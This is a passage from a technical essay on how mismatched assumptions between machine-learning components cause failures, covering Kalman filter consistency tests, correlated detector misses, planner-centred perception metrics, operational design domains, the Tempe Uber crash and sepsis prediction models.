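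A single run is weak evidence that a filter is sound. For one quantity, 95% of individual NEES values from a sound filter fall between 0.001 and 5.0, but the average over 50 independent runs should fall between 0.65 and 1.43. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) therefore recommends averaging over many simulated runs. In these tests, described in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023), a "truth model" generates both the true states and the measurements. The result depends on the errors engineers put into that model. If they draw independent Gaussian errors with covariance R, a correctly built filter will pass regardless of how the real detector behaves, just as the planner in the running example passed with a stand-in detector.

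The true state is rarely available on the road. Engineers can then use the normalized innovation squared (NIS), which replaces the estimation error with the innovation, the gap between a new measurement and the filter's prediction of it. This is a much weaker check, as the pedestrian example shows after 25 measurements:

| Detector's errors | Actual root-mean-square error | Computed standard deviation | Average NEES (should be 1) | Average NIS (should be 1) |
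|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 1 | 1 |
| Constant bias of 0.4 m | 0.41 m | 0.10 m | 17 | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between successive errors | 0.35 m | 0.10 m | 12 | 0.8 |

The estimate already includes the bias, so new measurements agree with it and the NIS looks perfect. Persistent errors even make the filter look slightly too cautious by this measure. A test for correlation between successive innovations could expose the persistent errors, but a bias present from the start does not show up in the innovations, so only a comparison with independently measured positions would reveal it.

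Raising R does not always fix an overconfident filter. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) tested a filter that tracks simulated drones by radio signals. Its NEES averaged 23.29 instead of the expected 4, and no single R made the filter consistent, because one angle had heavy-tailed errors and the filter did not model a correlation between axes. In the pedestrian example, compensating for the bias would require an R 17 times as large after 25 measurements and 65 times as large after 100.

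### Two detectors that miss the same person

Designers often add a second detector so that one can catch what the other misses. Let each miss a pedestrian with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The covariance of the two misses is *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), so the probability that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

If the misses are independent, *r* is 0 and only p² remains. With *p* = 0.01, as an illustration:

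| Correlation *r* | Chance that both miss | Multiple of the independent value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,025 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 198 | 51 |

The assumption of independence becomes more misleading as detectors improve. If both miss rates fall tenfold to 0.001 and *r* stays at 0.1, the joint miss rate is about 101 times the value under independence. Joint misses become only about 11 times rarer, instead of 100 times rarer as they would under independence.

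Two detectors that share no code can still have correlated misses, because some people are harder to detect than others. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are so hard to see that each detector misses a third of them, and each misses about 0.7% of the rest. Each detector then misses about 1% of pedestrians overall, and the correlation *r* between their misses is about 0.11, even if they err independently on any given pedestrian. Measuring this correlation takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 test pedestrians, a team would expect both detectors to miss the same pedestrian once if their misses were independent and 11 times if *r* were 0.1. The team would need far more pedestrians to test detectors with a miss rate of 0.1%.

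The classic test of whether failures are independent used conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities work separately to write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. They ran every version on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The experiment used student programmers and a single problem, so its numbers do not carry over to other systems. It shows that multiplying failure rates overstates the benefit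 of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless.

Learned models have more in common than those programs did, since developers often train them on overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. This suggests that using a different supplier doesn't guarantee independent errors, although the study tested text models rather than pedestrian detectors, and the 60% is not a value of *r*.

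One response is to combine only evidence that is plausibly independent. Li and Guivant (2020), in *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking*, built a tracker that merges classifications of an object only when they come from frames showing it from very different angles. This avoids counting similar views as separate evidence. It would not help when the classifier gets an object wrong from every angle.

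### Errors that matter by place and moment

A planner needs detections of particular objects at particular times, but developers usually rank detectors by averages. Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision and recall over all confidence cut-offs and averages the result over object classes. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a driving dataset, gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately the matched boxes capture position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. Neither score depends on where the car was heading.

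Kaul and colleagues convert perception errors into the braking they would demand. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a car travelling at speed *v* with reaction time *t* must decelerate at

v² / (2(R − v·t)).

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, when its detector misses a standing pedestrian for two seconds, or 20 frames. If she is 73 metres away when the misses begin, the braking required to stop in time rises from 0.7 to 1.0 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. If she is 33 metres away, it rises from 1.7 to 5 m/s², and at 28 metres it reaches 10 m/s², about the limit of a car's brakes. The misses affect recall equally in all three cases because the number of missed frames is the same.

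Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors across two datasets and three detection pipelines fell below their thresholds for criticality. One pipeline produced fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 tracks against 40,172) but about 50% more unnecessary braking in total, because its phantoms lasted longer. The method is deliberately conservative and does not account for lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding cases to examine, not for certifying safety.

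A more direct approach is to run a planner and see what changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so. They give it the true objects in a scene, then the detected ones, and compare the two predictions:

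PKL = Σ D_KL(planned position given true objects ‖ planned position given detections),

where the sum runs over future time steps and D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. A perfect detector scores 0. When the researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS stayed about the same whichever five they chose, while PKL penalised the loss of nearby or fast vehicles more heavily.

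They also showed online workers 75 scenes in which the two metrics gave opposite rankings of which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. The study measured human opinion rather than collisions, the errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, did measure collisions and got a less favourable result for planner-centred metrics. They put 16 detectors into the same driving system and ran each on 36 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. NDS and average precision each had a correlation of about 0.90 with the number of collisions. Two measures of how far detection errors shifted the planned path had correlations of only 0.77 and 0.65. Average precision with more weight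 on nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. The study did not test PKL, and it used only one planner. Reliance on a single planner is a limitation of the whole approach. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) notes that planner-centred scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

Liao and colleagues also account for where errors occur, but their measure does not use a planner. It checks whether a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. In their earlier simulations, a combination of this measure and NDS correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for mAP. They then trained a driving model with more emphasis on the parts of objects nearest the car. Its collision rate on recorded scenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its NDS also fell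 slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team choosing by NDS would have picked the version with more collisions.

Even a high correlation across detectors doesn't rule out failure at a particular moment. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that score well but still cause a crash. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. Before the search, they tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of realistic detector errors per scenario. The search first hides one vehicle completely and finds the shortest gap in detection that still causes a collision. It then restores detections at random, with small errors in position and orientation, and keeps each change that raises the score without preventing the crash. The table shows the results when the search maximised NDS, where a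 perfect score is 1.

| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle in lane | 148 | 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 67 | 615 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking | 22 | 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 27 | 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn | 1 | 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. Most of the crash-causing errors scored above the 99th percentile of what a leading detector achieved on real data. Some shifted an object's position step by step over neighbouring frames, which produced wrong estimates in the system's Kalman filter because it assumes that errors do not persist from frame to frame.

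Nobody knows how often such sequences would arise by chance. Sadeghi and colleagues found that small random changes usually prevented the crash, so each dangerous sequence is fairly isolated. But the sequences were quite likely under their model of the detector's errors, compared with real ones, and the probability of all the sequences the search missed cannot be added up. The 100 clean samples per scenario are only limited reassurance, since a system that crashed in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

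## Operational design domains as promises about coverage

The planner's team in the running example could reasonably ask in which conditions the detector's 95% recall holds. In the car industry, the usual answer is an operational design domain (ODD), a list of the conditions that developers designed an automated driving system for. It might list city streets with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain and in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility. The planner's team would naturally take this to mean that the detector finds 95% of pedestrians in each of those conditions. But the detector's specification only requires 95% on average over a test set, which may contain hardly any fog.

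### What the standards define

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, location, time of day, traffic and type of road. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The definition describes what developers intended and does not specify recall or any other measure of performance under those conditions.

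ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) covers how to write an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and lighting) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Under its rules, an ODD often includes whatever it does not exclude. Listing a general attribute includes everything below it in the hierarchy, so the ODD for a system that can handle only light rain should limit rain to under 2.5 mm an hour. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it that is not explicitly excluded. A developer can therefore easily write an ODD that covers far more than anyone has tested.

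ISO also defines a target operational domain (the real-world conditions where people expect the system to work) and a current operational domain (the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment). ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so a vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD.

### Declared, tested and encountered conditions

None of these definitions refers to a component's training data. The conditions declared in the ODD can differ from those in a learned component's training and test data, and also from those the vehicle meets on the road.

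If the vehicle drives into heavy snow and its ODD excludes snow, it has left its ODD, and if it detects this, it can slow down or stop. Now suppose it drives into fog at dawn, which the ODD includes but the test set barely contains. The detector has passed its recall test and the vehicle is inside its ODD, so the planner keeps its normal speed. This is an assumption mismatch about coverage, because the detector's team never promised that the tested recall would hold in fog.

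ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, which should reveal conditions that have no tests. A single foggy scenario would close such a gap in the comparison but provide almost no evidence about recall in fog. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the detector must find all of 59 independent pedestrians, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the ODD combines five kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting and four types of road, showing this for every combination takes 60 × 59 = 3,540 pedestrians, and more if the detector misses any.

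### Separate domains in aviation

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, assigns an operational domain (OD) to an AI-based system and a separate ODD to each "AI/ML constituent" within it. A constituent includes the model and its pre- and post-processing, so it corresponds closely to a component as defined here.

EASA's reason is that a system-level description is not detailed enough for the people who select data and train the model. For a hypothetical camera-based landing aid, the OD might specify daytime approaches to certain runways in good visibility. The constituent's ODD would also need to specify the angle of the sun, the range of sizes at which the runway appears in the image and how much dirt can be on the lens. Developers use the ODD to choose and prepare the training data, and later to monitor the data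 arriving in operation.

The shared vocabulary can also cause confusion. In the car standards, "ODD" usually refers to the whole driving system, which makes it closer to aviation's "OD". A planner's team that receives a document headed "ODD" needs to know whether it describes the whole system or only the machine-learning component.

Separating the domains also means that someone has to connect them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes allocating the operational domain through each layer of the system that contains machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do this and how to keep the levels traceable to each other. EASA also expects applicants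 to demonstrate that the ODD is complete, but Stefani (2026) points out that an ODD is often just a list, and that writing the list falls far short of demonstrating that tests cover it.

The guidance is still changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as a proposal.

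### Measuring recall situation by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how much an object detector's performance under particular conditions can differ from its pooled score. They trained a YOLOv12 detector on the Berkeley DeepDrive driving images and grouped its results on the 10,000 validation images by conditions such as weather and time of day.

Their method divides the ODD into situations, each a combination of conditions such as "foggy, dawn or dusk". Each component has an assume-guarantee contract, whose guarantees depend on assumptions about the component's surroundings. The assumptions are beliefs about which situation the component is in. The guarantees estimate how likely the component is to behave correctly in each situation.

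The estimates come from Bayesian updating. If the detector has found *r* people and missed *s* in a situation, its estimated recall is

E = (r + a·W) / (r + s + W),

and the uncertainty is

u = W / (r + s + W).

Here *a* is a prior guess at the recall and W is the weight of that guess, measured in imaginary observations. The study uses *a* = 0.5 and W = 2, so each situation starts as if the detector had already found one person and missed one. The uncertainty is 1 with no data and falls as observations are added.

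A vehicle's situation may be uncertain, so the method splits each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If conditions are 80% likely to be clear and 20% likely to be foggy, a miss adds 0.8 to the count of misses in clear weather and 0.2 to the count in fog. Herd and colleagues tried the method in a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, and after 5,000 cycles the estimates had converged towards the true values. However, the simulation always provided the true situation, so it did not test the splitting.

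On the real images, the results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector found 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk (23%), and the prior raises the estimate to 25%. If the 22 observations were independent, the true recall would probably be between about 10% and 44%, well below the pooled figure. They may not be independent, since several people can appear in one image and a patch of thick fog could hide all of them. The evidence strongly suggests a problem in these conditions but does not establish its size.

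Missing all 22 people would have lowered the detector's pooled recall by only 0.02 percentage points. Even if the detector had found all 22, the team could have claimed with 95% confidence only that recall in such fog was above about 87%.

If the planner from the first section needs one detection in five frames, and misses are independent, as its team assumes, then with the pooled recall the chance of missing someone in all five is 0.347⁵, about 1 in 200. With a recall of 0.25, it is 0.75⁵, or nearly 1 in 4. These chances overstate the danger to people close to the car, because the recall figures also include distant and partly hidden people, but the ratio shows how much a planner could gain from information about which situation it is in.

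Herd and colleagues also combined the separate estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurred. The overall recall was again 0.653, but the uncertainty was about 21 times the pooled value (0.00174 compared with 0.000081). By the formula for *u*, that is the uncertainty expected from about 1,150 observations rather than 24,650. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was between 15 and 25 times the pooled value. Both uncertainties are still tiny, and even the larger one would not alert an engineer to a problem with fog. The estimates for individual situations are much more useful, because an engineer can use them to exclude a situation from the ODD or to collect more data there.

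Estimates for rare situations also need careful handling. The validation images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method gives an estimated recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the estimate comes entirely from the prior guess. A planner that used the 0.33 and ignored the uncertainty would create a new assumption mismatch by relying on a number nobody had measured.

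Evidence filed under the wrong situation is a bigger concern. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-daytime results into other situations to imitate a faulty weather classifier, and concluded that such errors mainly reduce the method's benefit and do not produce falsely precise results. Their formulas suggest that rare situations can be an exception. If 1% of the clear-daytime observations, about 42 people, were filed under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate of recall there would become much less accurate but look more reliable, because it would rise from 0.25 to 0.51 while its uncertainty fell from 0.083 to 0.030.

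The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with four values each produce about a million combinations, most of which would have no data. The method gives old observations the same weight as new ones, even if performance has drifted, and it gives no estimate for situations that nobody thought to define. Herd and colleagues tested a single component and left combining contracts for future work, so they have not yet shown that a planner can use these estimates safely.

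### Tempe: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

Weather and lighting are fairly easy to list in an ODD. People's behavior on the road is harder to list, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's automated driving division struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

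The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but over the next few seconds the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and never as a pedestrian. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, but the software stopped using them to predict her path whenever the classification changed. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lanes.

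The Board also found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had introduced to avoid hard braking for false alarms. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

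In effect, the prediction software relied on stable classifications, which the classification software did not provide, and on pedestrians crossing only where the design expected them. Calling this an assumption mismatch is partly an inference, because the Board did not compare each part with its own specification. The crash also had other causes. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety risk assessment and supervision of operators.

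Even a carefully written ODD might not have exposed the gap. ISO's scheme puts operating conditions in the ODD and the behaviour of other road users in test scenarios. An ODD could therefore correctly list the road, the darkness, the speed and the presence of pedestrians without showing whether the software can cope with someone crossing between junctions.

### Robotaxi recalls

Such gaps have also appeared in commercial service. In the United States, a company that fixes a safety defect with a software update must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, even if no vehicle returns to a workshop. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers across a roadway. These objects are ordinary in a city, but a chain is thin, and the road is visible behind it.

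In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Here the gap concerned what other drivers must do when a school bus stops. The car had to recognise the bus, detect its signals and stay stopped until they were off.

Under ISO's rule for zones, an ODD that includes a city district also includes the district's chained driveways and school buses, unless the developer excludes them. The recall descriptions concern the driving software as a whole, so they do not reveal whether perception missed something or planning responded badly to what perception reported. They show gaps in what the systems covered but are weaker evidence of a mismatch between particular components.

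### Monitoring the ODD while driving

A vehicle can check whether it is still within the conditions that its ODD defines. ISO expects the automated driving system to make this check, though in trials a safety operator or dispatcher may do it instead. The limits can depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. If the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, it should switch to a more limited mode, ask a person to take over or enter a safe state. It needs to predict the exit early enough to act, so a monitor that detects fog only once the car is in it may be too late.

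Developers also have to decide how long a condition must last before it counts as leaving the ODD. SAE International describes a highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system continues by using a map, other sensors and the vehicle ahead. When they disappear for longer, it asks the driver to take over. A planner's team that took "clearly visible lane lines" literally would wrongly expect visible lines on those short stretches, even with a monitor working as designed.

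ODD monitoring depends on perceiving the conditions correctly, often with the same cameras that the conditions impair. It also checks only the conditions someone has written down. The car in fog at dawn is inside its ODD, so even a perfect monitor would raise no alarm. Before it could, engineers would have to learn from results like those of Herd and colleagues that the detector performs badly there, and then narrow the ODD. Monitoring whether the assumptions of a formal contract still hold has the same problem.

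### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much each new input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is large, without requiring a list of conditions. It can examine the input itself, the network's internal activity or the network's output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and distinguishes several kinds of unfamiliar input that call for different responses.

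- In a covariate shift, familiar objects look different because of fog, darkness or a faulty sensor. Filtering out noise or switching to another sensor may help.
- In a semantic shift, a familiar type of object has unusual attributes or appears in an unusual setting. Examples are people in winter coats, for a detector trained in summer, and an overturned truck. Neither noise filtering nor a back-up sensor solves this.
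- A novelty belongs to no category the model knows, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs. The model cannot give a correct answer, so the vehicle needs a response that does not depend on getting one.

However, Ferreira and colleagues stress that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors, and they recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions. The counts from Herd and colleagues support this. An ideal alarm for fog at dawn or dusk would have gone off for 17 of the detector's 8,549 missed people. Another 1,484 misses happened in clear daytime conditions, where an alarm for unusual weather should stay silent. The fog alarm could still be valuable, because a car can slow down for the whole foggy stretch, but it would not go off for most of the misses.

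False alarms also limit a monitor's usefulness. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones, and one frame in a thousand is unfamiliar. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. At ten frames a second, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, and no car could brake for all of them. The team might have the car respond only after five flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one in 90 hours of driving. But a harmless oddity, such as an unfamiliar advertisement on the bus ahead, stays in view across frames, just as a missed pedestrian does. By assuming independence, the monitor's designers would make the same mistake as the planner's team.

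## Clinical risk thresholds when the population changes

The monitor for unfamiliar camera frames raised mostly false alarms because unfamiliar frames were so rare. Hospital alerts can have the same problem. A prediction model estimates each patient's risk of a condition, and staff get an alert when the estimate is high. The developers measure the model's accuracy on one group of patients, and a hospital then uses it on another, where the condition may be rarer, the patients may differ in other ways, or staff may record the condition differently. The model can still meet its specification while far fewer of its alerts are correct.

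### From a risk score to an alert

The model turns a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a score. The hospital picks a cut-off, and a score at or above it triggers an action, such as a blood test or a course of antibiotics.

The rule that the braking planner used to weigh two costs also sets the cut-off here. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting on a patient who has the condition and *H* the net harm of acting on one who doesn't. For a patient with risk *p*, acting is worthwhile when

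*p* / (1 − *p*) > *H* / *B*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the risk threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies it to prostate biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue to test for cancer. A man who would accept a biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% or more, but not at a lower one, implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

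More effective treatments have lower thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and has a 1% chance of causing a serious side-effect. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when a tenth of the patient's risk exceeds 1%, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug halved the risk, the threshold would be 2%.

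As in the planner's case, comparing a score with the threshold makes sense only if the score is calibrated.

### The same alert at two prevalences

Suppose a model has a sensitivity (the clinical term for recall) of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of people without the condition unflagged. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. These illustrative figures are for 1,000 patients:

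| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

A developer who promised this sensitivity and specificity has kept the promise in both hospitals. But a nurse who learned in the first hospital that about half the alerts are correct, and assumes the same in the second, is relying on a rate the developer never promised.

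The risk of an individual patient changes too. Suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 30%, and that this was correct where prevalence was 10%. The odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. Dividing by the old prior odds of 1/9 leaves the evidence from the patient's own data, a likelihood ratio of 3.86. Multiplying by the new prior odds of 1/49 gives odds of 0.079, or a risk of about 7%. As a formula,

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

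where π is the prevalence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives an equivalent rule from Bayes' theorem for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

A doctor who uses a 20% risk threshold and trusts the uncorrected score of 30% will act, even though the patient's true risk is 7% and the expected harm of acting is about three times the expected benefit. The hospital can either correct the scores or raise the cut-off for uncorrected scores to 58%, which corresponds to a true risk of 20%.

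The correction does not fix existing miscalibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size when prevalence changes. If the patient scored at 30% in the first hospital really had a 20% risk there, the corrected score of 7% should be about 4%.

### Prevalence, patient mix and recorded outcomes

The odds correction assumes that the model's inputs have the same distribution in both places among patients with the condition, and likewise among patients without it. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses causal reasoning to explain when this assumption is reasonable.

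A diagnostic model usually infers a disease from its effects, such as pneumonia from a high temperature. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms in a hospital where it is less common, so the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the model is no longer well calibrated. A prognostic model usually predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. A clinic with younger patients has fewer heart attacks, but the risk at a given age and cholesterol level is the same, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its sensitivity and specificity change.

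These two cases need opposite responses to the same fall in the overall rate. If the heart attack rate drops from 10% to 2% only because a clinic's patients are younger, a patient with a calibrated score of 30% still has a 30% risk. The odds correction would wrongly reduce it to 7%.

| What changed | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration | Odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | Unchanged | Lost | Works |
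| Mix of patient characteristics alone | Change | Kept, if the model was calibrated for every kind of patient | Makes correct scores wrong |
| A hidden factor that affects both characteristics and outcome | Change | Lost | Not enough |
| How staff record the outcome | Can change | Usually lost | Usually fails |

Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. He measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When researchers tested the models on new patients, the variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models.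 The data also contained nothing on calibration, so half of the theory remains untested.

Real cases are also rarely this simple. A diagnostic model may use age, which is a cause of disease rather than an effect. Systematic reviews find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, a pattern known as the spectrum effect, probably partly because places with more disease also see more severe or complicated disease. Van Amsterdam warns, based on the theory, that if neither AUC nor calibration changes between two hospitals, the hospitals were probably too similar to test the model.

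The way staff record an outcome can change even when the patients do not. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They judged the same scores from 198,494 hospital visits by three standard definitions of sepsis, one from clinical research, one from hospital quality reporting and one from public health surveillance.

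| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Median time from arrival to sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event (surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |
| SEP-1 (quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |

The patients and the scores were identical, so all the differences come from the definitions, which pick out different patients at different times. AUC changed as a result, whereas a pure prevalence shift would have left it unchanged. An analyst who saw only the incidence fall from 2.9% to 2.0% might mistake it for a prevalence shift and apply the odds correction.

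### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of this sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and other vendor-reported data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

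Michigan alerted staff at a score of 6 or more, within the range Epic suggested. This threshold flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The specificity was 83% and the PPV was 12%. Low prevalence explains only part of the low PPV, because at 7% prevalence a model with the sensitivity and specificity in the worked example would have a PPV of 38%. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so it rarely alerted doctors to a case they were not already treating.

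Later work suggests reasons for the gap. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and Epic judged it against outcome labels that were not clinical. A hospital that read the reported AUC as a measure of early warning was therefore mistaken.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system tunes on data from its own past patients. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. To compare sites, they set each site's cut-off to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

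| Site | Sepsis rate among analysed visits | AUC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. But a hospital could not safely use another hospital's cut-off. MetroHealth's cut-off of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, which needs a cut-off of 14 to catch 60%.

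The table also shows that prevalence alone is a poor guide to how often alerts are right. MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate, yet its alerts were right more often because it flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, while Michigan flagged 17%. Patient mix probably accounts for much of this difference. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from referral centres for complex cases, where sepsis more often begins after admission and is harder to predict. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one health system. Among emergency patients whom staff had triaged as needing immediate care, 18% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.1% and 0.95 among less urgent patients. The AUC was lower in the more urgent group because very ill patients resemble one another whether or not they have sepsis.

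The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the sensitivity to about 42%.

PPV also depends on the time window. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each high score separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of them. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one case.

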